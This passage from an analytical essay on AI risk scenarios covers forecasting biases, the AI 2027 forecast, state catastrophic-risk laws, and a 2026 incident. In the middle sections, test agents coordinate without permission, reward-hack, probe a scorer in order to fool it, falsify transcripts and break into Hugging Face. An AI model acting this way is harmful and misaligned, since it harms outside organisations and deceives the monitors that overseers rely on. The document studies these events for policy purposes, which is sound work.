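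People sometimes mistakenly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and they make this error much more often when the two seem causally linked. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the same error.

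Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another 171 students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked possible police conclusions by likelihood. In one group, 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. In the other group, the statement about the killing added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and the share was 50%. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has the most effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader.

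AI scenarios rely on motives. The grid agent, for example, copies itself because its replacement would interrupt the service it was told to keep running. This motive may be realistic, and an engineer can use it to find a precaution. But an agent might also lock out its operators because of a bug or because a criminal had taken it over, so an estimate of how likely a lockout is has to include those cases too.

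Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the election. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, having some students also explain the imagined outcome made no further difference.

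Later experiments extended the finding to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined being arrested, for example, came to think it more likely to happen to them. In one study, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe to it.

### Experts who write their own scenarios

Students answering a questionnaire have little reason to think hard. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research later identified the superforecasters, tested scenario exercises on political experts. Consultants sell these exercises as a cure for overconfidence, on the grounds that they make clients imagine futures they would normally ignore. Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement reports the results of exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and on the Japanese economy.

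According to a summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's figures for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had described increasingly specific ways the country could break up, and while considering one, they found it hard to keep the others in mind. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate as well as less consistent.

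Scenarios most distorted the judgement of open-minded specialists, whom Tetlock calls foxes. Foxes are better forecasters in general, but his hedgehogs, who interpret most events through one big theory, dismissed the odd possibilities and did better on this task. A committee of thoughtful experts may therefore not be immune to the distortion.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that an AI agent will lock the operators out of a power grid. A colleague then asks about five ways it could happen, and the forecaster gives each of them 2%. If no two of the five can happen together, the estimates add up to 10%. Either the forecaster overlooked some possibilities at first or the five estimates are too high. Tetlock could check his experts' estimates against what happened in Canada, but there is no outcome to check for an AI catastrophe, so nobody can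 tell whether 10% is more accurate than 4%.

Scenario exercises work better when participants also learn about the errors scenarios can cause. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised test that began in September 2011. Some forecasters had 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught them to generate new futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Others had 45 minutes of probability training, which covered reference classes, averaging several estimates and common errors such as overconfidence. The rest had no training.

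Scenario training improved accuracy over the year, but probability training improved it more. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range used earlier for the grid forecast.

| Training | Alone, first week of a question | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
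| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped most when a question was new, but by the last week, teams with the training did slightly worse than untrained teams. Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training for the second year.

The result is encouraging, but the training combined imagining futures with warnings about the errors this causes, so the benefit may have come mostly from the warnings. The questions concerned ordinary political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, and stayed open for an average of 102 days. No one knows whether the same training would improve an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

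### Long chains and many paths

Sceptics accuse scenario writers of the conjunction fallacy. If a catastrophe needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the outcome is likely.

People who worry about catastrophe reply that sceptics mistake the chance of one story for the chance of the outcome. If there are ten independent paths to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A sceptic could be right that each story is unlikely and still badly underestimate the total risk. Risk also accumulates over time. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century.

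Both calculations assume independence. If the steps in a chain are linked, as the three steps of the grid failure are, multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure for the whole chain. When several paths tend to happen together, the calculation overestimates the chance that at least one occurs.

| | If independent | If linked as closely as possible |
|---|---|---|
| All of five steps at 80% | 33% | 80% |
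| All of five steps at 50% | 3% | 50% |
| At least one of ten paths at 3% | 26% | 3% |

If all ten paths require somebody to build a superintelligence, for instance, and the chance of this is 5%, their combined probability can't exceed 5%, however many such paths a writer adds. A reader should therefore check what the scenarios all depend on before adding up their probabilities.

Gary Marcus has applied the sceptics' arithmetic to *AI 2027*. According to Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, he gave each of eight conditions in the story a 5% chance and got a probability of 0.0000000039% for the whole. The multiplication is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5%. At 50% each, the eight conditions give 0.4%, and at 80% they give 17%. Some of the conditions presumably also make others more likely. The figure is for events unfolding as described,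 which Daniel Kokotajlo, the story's lead author, considers extremely improbable. It is very little help in estimating the chance that people lose control of AI in some other way.

Tversky and Kahneman's paper supports both sides. They warn that details make a story too convincing, but also that judging probabilities by scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. In their example, the success of a careful plan makes a good story because each step follows from the last, but any of many small mishaps could make the plan fail.

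A developer's plan for keeping control of its models can seem more likely to succeed than it is. If five things have to go right and each independently has a 95% chance, all five will go right only about 77% of the time. Executives who describe smoothly how testing, monitoring and shutdown will work may therefore overestimate the chance of success, just as writers of doom scenarios may overestimate the chance of catastrophe. If the measures are backups for one another, so that only one has to work, the plan is far safer than any single measure.

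### Whether AI 2027 has been accurate

A scenario with dates can be tested more directly by comparing its predictions with what happens. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. It later revised the figure upwards.

If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, everything in it would take about one and a half times as long. The committee's vote on Agent-4, which comes in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would instead come after about 46 months, in February 2029. This conversion is rough, because the story's later progress depends on AI speeding up its own development, and a small delay in that speed-up could delay later events by much more.

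A grade of 65% is respectable for writing about the future of technology. But the team graded its own story, and it had to decide which predictions to count and how to convert a mixture of hits and misses into a single pace. An outsider could reasonably have chosen differently. To the team's credit, it published a grade below 100% and, as Future Scouting reports, offered bounties for detailed criticism.

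The outside criticism is mostly about method. Future Scouting relays an analysis by the blogger titotal of the model behind the dates. In the model, AI's progress accelerates because each doubling of the length of task AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal found neither a justification for the 10% nor any allowance for uncertainty about it. This figure strongly affects the forecast. If the first doubling took six months (an invented figure), ten doublings would take 60 months at a steady rate, but about 39 months with the 10% reduction. The whole endless series of doublings would fit into 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so AI could do tasks of any length within five years. With a 5% reduction, this would take ten years.

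Future Scouting objects that graphs and equations made guesses like this scenario look like science. The scenario's writers responded to some of the criticism by moving their median dates back by about a year and a half. They also stopped describing it as "roughly our median guess" and placed it nearer the fast end of what they thought possible. Readers who had taken it as the most likely future were entitled to feel misled, although a later date would not make the ending less dangerous.

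Some of the newsletter's own objections are weaker. One is that current AI designs have shown no evidence of the abstract reasoning and creativity that scientific research needs. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement to investors that Claude does more and more of the company's research, even allowing for the company's interest in saying so.

The grade also has little to do with the catastrophe in the ending. The predictions for 2025 were mainly about how fast AI would improve. Someone who expected rapid progress but easily controlled models would have made much the same predictions, so their accuracy doesn't support the authors' view of the danger over that person's. The ending depends on Agent-4 acquiring goals of its own and hiding them, and on managers carrying on regardless. To test those parts in advance, researchers would have to look for hidden goals in real models and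 see how companies respond to signs of them.

### What months of argument changed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 suggests that months of detailed argument may not move people far, even though a single added clause can triple a professional's estimate. In this contest, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the institute's report, quoted by Convergence Analysis, participants exchanged "millions of words and thousands of forecasts" without converging. The organisers called this failure the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament.

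The two findings are compatible. Tversky and Kahneman's participants had probably never thought about the events in question, so almost any hint could influence them. The tournament's participants had firm views and were trying to persuade each other. Tetlock's experts were not novices either, but they were inventing their own stories. People may resist other people's scenarios and be taken in by the ones they write themselves, though these studies weren't designed to test that.

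The tournament's organisers went on to study the disagreement directly. *Tetlock CV Oct 2025* lists a 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis*, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to study the question that divides them. This lets each side say in advance what evidence would change its mind, which a persuasion contest does not require.

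Scenarios should be compared with AI forecasts made without them, which are not very accurate either. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis was more favourable to them, but also found that questions about AI are harder than most. Their answers to yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. In a large survey of AI experts, answers also changed with the phrasing of the question, so a policymaker who gave up scenarios to avoid bias would still be relying on judgements that depend on wording.

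### Uses that need no probability

Ignoring an unlikely event can do as much harm as exaggerating it. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) recall that American authorities had warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The authorities did not act because they "found the plot highly unlikely", in effect treating a small probability as zero.

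Montgomery and Nelson recommend using scenarios to explore what an event would do and what conditions might lead to it, without estimating its probability. For example, in the 2001 Dark Winter exercise, former officials played out a smallpox attack on the United States. The exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities disagreed about who should decide what. Both problems existed regardless of how likely a smallpox attack was, and both would matter in a natural epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman similarly say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but are highly misleading as the main way of judging its probability.

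Tabletop exercises on AI could be useful in the same way. The AI Futures Project values its own partly because each player pursues the interests of a role, which tends to rule out stories in which someone implausibly fails to react. But players also invent the events together, much as Tetlock's experts did, so their estimates of the danger after the game deserve less trust than their list of unprepared agencies. The organisers could measure how much the game shifts these estimates by asking for them before and after it, and by giving a comparison group an ordinary briefing on the same facts.

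Scenarios chosen without regard to probability can distort policy. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND research institute assumed a surprise attack on the United States, according to a study that Montgomery and Nelson cite. Such an attack was very unlikely, and planning for it encouraged governments to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely. Before the invasion of Iraq, some American officials held that a 1% chance of a threat had to be treated as a certainty. Under that rule, anyone who can describe a frightening possibility can demand a response to it.

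An AI scenario could do similar damage. A president who reads about a race with China and concludes that it is unavoidable may speed up American development and so help cause the race. Future Scouting accuses *AI 2027* of undermining international cooperation in this way. The AI Futures Project has since published a scenario in which the two countries reach a deal, which partly answers this criticism, but the more alarming scenario reached the public first.

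### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Scenario writers know about most of these problems. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a story in great detail can make its author overestimate how likely it is. It also admits that readers can't tell from a story which parts its author is sure of, since it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Its remedies are to state its confidence in footnotes and supplementary material, use outside reviewers, and write several scenarios with different starting conditions.

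Using several scenarios is a sensible way to avoid fixing on one future, but it does not prevent the error in Tetlock's exercise, which came from considering many futures. Montgomery and Nelson add that decision-makers who receive a set of scenarios often fix on one of them anyway, and may be even less sure how likely each is. Estimators should therefore say whether the scenarios overlap, include a line for everything else, and check that the probabilities add up to no more than 100%. Mellers and colleagues' scenario training taught the last of these, and its results are the best evidence for any safeguard discussed here.

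Scenario writers can easily state how confident they are in their predictions, and doing so helps anyone who later checks those predictions against events. Whether it helps readers is less clear, since they may remember the story but not how confident the writers were. An inexpensive experiment could settle this by giving some readers *AI 2027* with its notes on confidence and others the story alone, then asking both groups a month later how likely they think its events are.

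Montgomery and Nelson also want scenario writers to change as little about the present as possible. They would rule out near-term breakthroughs and machine learning methods that do not yet exist, while still requiring at least one new idea. This would keep out a lot of nonsense. But they wrote in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and a writer who followed their rules strictly would have had trouble describing the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026. When a technology changes quickly, rules like these reduce false alarms but make writers more likely to miss real dangers.

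Carpenter and colleagues propose separating the underwriters who make the estimates from the people who write the scenarios. This deals with an author's attachment to a story, but it does less to limit the story's effect on readers. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the sentence about Poland, and it still led them to an estimate more than three times as high. An underwriter who receives a "thick" narrative full of causes and motives is more exposed to this effect than they were.

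The experiments suggest a small change to the procedure. The agency could ask underwriters to estimate the chance of the event alone, such as an AI agent locking operators out of a large grid for a week, before sending them the story. Underwriters who then raised their estimate would have to name a fact or weakness they had not considered. If they could name one, such as the agent's access to the backups, the agency could ask an engineer whether real companies allow it. If they could not, the agency should keep the first estimate.

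## Whether real incidents can replace hypothetical ones

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers although nobody had told them to. Legislators no longer need a hypothetical scenario to show that this can happen. Whether they still need hypothetical scenarios about anything worse depends on exactly what investigators saw.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. It launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July.

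Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. By OpenAI's count, no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in a service OpenAI provided for downloading software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. For the investigation, two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

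Between 11 and 13 July the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code and data. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can already use. The two models are comparable in scale, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. In OpenAI's account, its own staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face's credentials among files that the agents had stored. (In Singal's version, Hugging Face told OpenAI.)

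OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing within days. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Senator Josh Hawley accused the company of knowing about "rogue behavior" and letting the evaluations continue. OpenAI's own report supports this claim about the on-call staff, but adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages meant.

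OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. A week later Representative Ted Lieu said in an interview that advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece, points out that none of these incidents led to consequential harm, and likens them to the signals that American intelligence received before September 2001. The comparison assumes that something worse will follow, which the incidents alone can't show.

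### Why the agents did it

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the testers did not intend.

METR concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had little need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check their transcripts, the records of everything they did, and to reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated their way to full marks without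 the attack, by handing in the flags they had calculated.

METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since an agent that already has the answer gains nothing by stealing it. The difference matters for policy because an agent that steals answers is ignoring its supervisors, while one that studies the scorer is working on how to deceive one of them. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

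Nobody who investigated found malice. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In every case METR saw, the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. Less reassuringly, METR found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in anyway.

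METR's findings on motive are less certain than its headcount. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR found no case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

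### What the attack did not test

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. Its own data partly undermine this description. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch, and that serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents had risen sharply. But OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that models are over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. If that result holds, most of the danger comes from tests like this one, which companies will keep running without the usual safeguards.

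METR describes no attempt by the agents to avoid being switched off. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack faded. By then all eleven of its most important coordinators had gone. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, the remaining agents in METR's examples waited, or told the others that a key no longer worked. Many had earlier risked failing their own tasks, and some had crashed their own runs, to gather information for the group. The invented grid agent does nearly the opposite when it copies itself to avoid replacement, a difference that matters for writing realistic scenarios.

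On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems. An intrusion can therefore continue after the agents that started it are gone, even if none of them planned for that.

METR also couldn't say whether the agents would have done something more harmful if it had served their purpose. The Decoder reports that METR had listed this among the questions an investigation should answer, along with whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question. The first is now harder to answer because OpenAI has cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers.

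Most importantly, people recovered from the incident. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI began rebuilding what the agents had compromised. An incident like this can show which defences failed, but not whether people would also recover from a larger one.

### From a thousand agents to hundreds of thousands

On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave evidence on the attack to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He published his five-minute talk two days later as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). It moves from observation to scenario within a few sentences. He said that the "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong", and that if the big companies automate AI research, they will have swarms "hundreds of times larger".

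| Claim in the testimony | Kind of claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm was about a thousand strong | Observation | METR counted 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack |
| The agents knew they were exceeding their task | Observation | Their written reasoning |
| There is about a 50% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 | Forecast | Kokotajlo's judgement |
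| Companies would then have swarms hundreds of times larger | Scenario | How he expects an automated company to work |
| People might not notice misbehaviour until it is too late | Scenario | Three trends in how models behave |

The weak point is the word "swarm", which changes meaning between the two sentences. It first refers to agents that had joined forces without permission, then to a company's whole workforce of agents, most of which might be doing what they were told. The right comparison for a whole workforce is the one OpenAI launched in July, which already numbered in the tens of thousands. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain running 200,000 copies of Agent-3. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents for the test, OpenBrain's workforce is ten times as large, which is not a far-fetched increase.

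It is much harder to say how many agents would act together. In July only a small minority of the agents used the message board, but nearly all of those present when the attack began took part. The others may have stayed out only because they never found the board, in which case far more agents might join if they shared an official channel. Another explanation is that agents rebel mainly when their tasks are impossible, so giving them solvable tasks would keep the group small. OpenAI's figures give some support to the second explanation, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model has solved. But agents given those tasks also had the most reason to look for help, which could be how they found the board, so the figures don't rule out the first explanation.

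A larger group might also be easier to catch. In early July, agents sent so much traffic to OpenAI's software service that it crashed, which set off an investigation. METR also saw agents duplicate work and come into conflict. Kokotajlo would presumably reply that better agents will be harder to notice. He told the senators that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, that their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and that they are getting much better at hacking. The falsified transcripts are some evidence for this because they show that agents can tamper with records, although in July the agents were not trying to hide from people.

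His two recommendations depend on different parts of the testimony. He wants much more transparency, and complains that METR could look into only one of several incidents. A senator can accept that recommendation based only on what happened in July. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the same hearing for more public disclosure, and his request did not depend on the possibility of larger swarms. Hawley's view of liability, "if you break it, you pay for it" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), did not depend on it either.

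Kokotajlo also wants the leading companies to cut the share of their computing power that they spend on AI research from about half to perhaps 10%. This cut would have done little to stop agents in an existing test from breaking out. The proposal makes sense mainly to someone who accepts the forecast and the scenario, and the senators should have been told how far the evidence supported it.

### How much evidence a rule should need

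Researchers were arguing about this well before July. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues argue that evidence about AI's capabilities and harms should shape the rules. The case for this is strong, because every rule burdens somebody, and a rule against the wrong danger uses up money and attention that could have gone to a real one. Evidence also gives people who disagree about the future something they can check together. A rule about what agents may write in a software store would have seemed eccentric in June, but by September anyone could read how the lack of one had led to a break-in.

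Bommasani and colleagues want governments to use policy to produce evidence rather than simply wait for it, for example through testing before release, disclosure by the companies, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to the wider movement for evidence-based policy. They value evidence, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are new or hard to measure. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. The three researchers conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to find and study risks, and they list 15 goals to that end, including independent risk assessments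 and incident reports.

They also worry that the industry influences what evidence there is, and METR's investigation shows how this can happen even when a company cooperates. OpenAI chose the period that METR examined and could redact any non-public information. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that while drafting it kept in mind that a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. If a law has to wait for evidence of this kind, the companies have some say in when that evidence arrives.

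The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both recommend that governments compel or encourage companies to disclose more. They would be less helpful to a senator who has to decide now on Kokotajlo's limit on computing power, because no incident could yet provide the evidence for that decision.

The first International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but those that wait may be unprepared if AI improves suddenly. One way out is to agree on measures in advance and apply them only when a specified warning sign appears. In 2026, an OpenAI agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began two months later, which was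 too little time for a legislature to pass a law. Somebody who had already listed unauthorized communication between agents as a reason to halt testing might have halted it in June. But to list it, they would have had to imagine where such communication could lead.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took a middle course. Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, and Bommasani was one of the report's lead writers. The report called for policy based on evidence, but said that simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies could count as evidence alongside observed harm. It argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. It recommended more transparency, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting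 harmful events.

This is more sensible than waiting for casualties, but the nuclear example is an easier case. Like the asteroid estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor accept, it rests on tested physics, and nobody has an equivalent theory for a large group of agents. Designers can build any assumptions they like into a simulation of loss of control, so a regulator who accepts it as evidence has to ask which parts anyone has checked.

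### Harms that have no small version

People can learn about a large harm from smaller ones if both have the same causes and the smaller ones happen often enough and leave a record. Much of what agents did in July meets these conditions. Engineers learn from each break-in which barrier failed, and from the next one whether the repair worked. Most fraud and hacking by criminals who use AI also meets these conditions.

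A run of harmless incidents is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that 30 similar, independent break-ins by AI agents end without a catastrophe. If each had a 9.5% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of getting through all 30 would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. So the record would just about rule out a risk of one in ten per incident, but not one in twenty. It would also be weak evidence about agents more capable than the ones involved.

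Real incidents are only a partial guide to biological misuse. A failed attempt to make a pathogen can show where amateurs get stuck and which supplier should have refused an order. But with a pathogen that spreads from person to person, there may be no small incident to learn from, because the first successful release could become a pandemic.

Incidents are least useful for understanding the kind of loss of control that Kokotajlo fears. If agents hide their actions well enough, there is no incident to study, so the public record consists of cases in which they failed to hide or did not try. Stuart Russell argues that a system expecting to be shut down would avoid any accident people could recover from, which would also leave no earlier incident to study. Gradual enfeeblement might never produce a single identifiable event, and a permanent loss of control can happen only once. A government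 that prepared for nothing worse than another incident like July's would be making the mistake behind the Lucretius problem, which is to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

Experiments could close some of the gap. Researchers could rebuild the conditions of July inside a sealed network and raise the stakes, so that helping the other agents would mean, for example, cutting the power to what looks like a hospital. This would test whether agents would have gone further, a question METR had to leave out. The hospital would be invented, but researchers would observe what the agents actually did. Legislators would learn something important if the agents cut the power, but a refusal might only mean that the agents had recognised the test.

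## What laws on catastrophic AI risk take from scenarios and from warnings

About nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California adopted a law that lists cyberattacks by unsupervised AI among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Laws like this one are a practical test of the dispute because they have to specify what companies must do. Their text shows what the drafters took from imagined events, what they took from developers' warnings, and what they left for others to work out.

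### Which harms count, and how large they have to be

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The text that passed both chambers, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), listed three kinds of "critical harm" and added a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity.

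Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI legislation, gives the definition on which most of the law depends. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

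- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's three behaviours and both thresholds. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

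The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. The code uses the term "systemic risk" without setting a threshold for deaths or damage.

| Law or code | Status | Models covered | Harms named | Size of harm | Who works out how it could happen |
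|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by AI under limited supervision, anything comparable | "Mass casualties" or, except for weapons, $500 million | The developer, before training |
| SB 53, California | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | The three behaviours listed above | Over 50 people or $1 billion | The developer |
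| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The developer |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Over 10²⁶ operations | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The developer, with an outside auditor to check compliance |
| EU code | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Presumed to be those over 10²⁵ operations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | No figure | The developer, by writing scenarios |

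An earlier draft of SB 53 set the limit at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and a later draft lowered it to 50. In all three state laws, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, so CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* goes too far in saying that only the larger companies must comply.

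### A catastrophe in one sentence

California's definition of catastrophic risk is a minimal scenario. It includes an actor (the model), an act, a causal link and an outcome, but no date, motive, intermediate steps or attempts to prevent the outcome.

Even this much detail determines which disasters the law covers. The hypothetical grid agent is covered because it evades its user's control and several hundred people die. Gradual enfeeblement is not, because there is no single incident. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost 100,000 families $20,000 each would not be covered either. The losses would total $2 billion, but each theft is a separate incident, and a court would have to stretch the meaning of "incident" to add them up.

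Which cyberattacks a law covers depends heavily on the scenario its drafters had in mind. SB 1047 covered a model that gave people precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal gang that supervises its model throughout an attack on a hospital network appears to fall outside the definition. The drafters may have thought ordinary criminal law was enough to deal with the gang, but that law does not require the developer to assess the danger beforehand.

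The prosecutor in Neil Chilson's fictional scenario relied on SB 1047's catch-all clause. SB 53 has no such clause, so the prosecutor would also find it harder to bring a case under that law. The faulty update caused $400 million in damage, which is below SB 53's threshold, and the model did none of the three things on the law's list. It is not known whether anyone who worked on SB 53 had read Chilson's article, but the law doesn't have the weakness he found in SB 1047.

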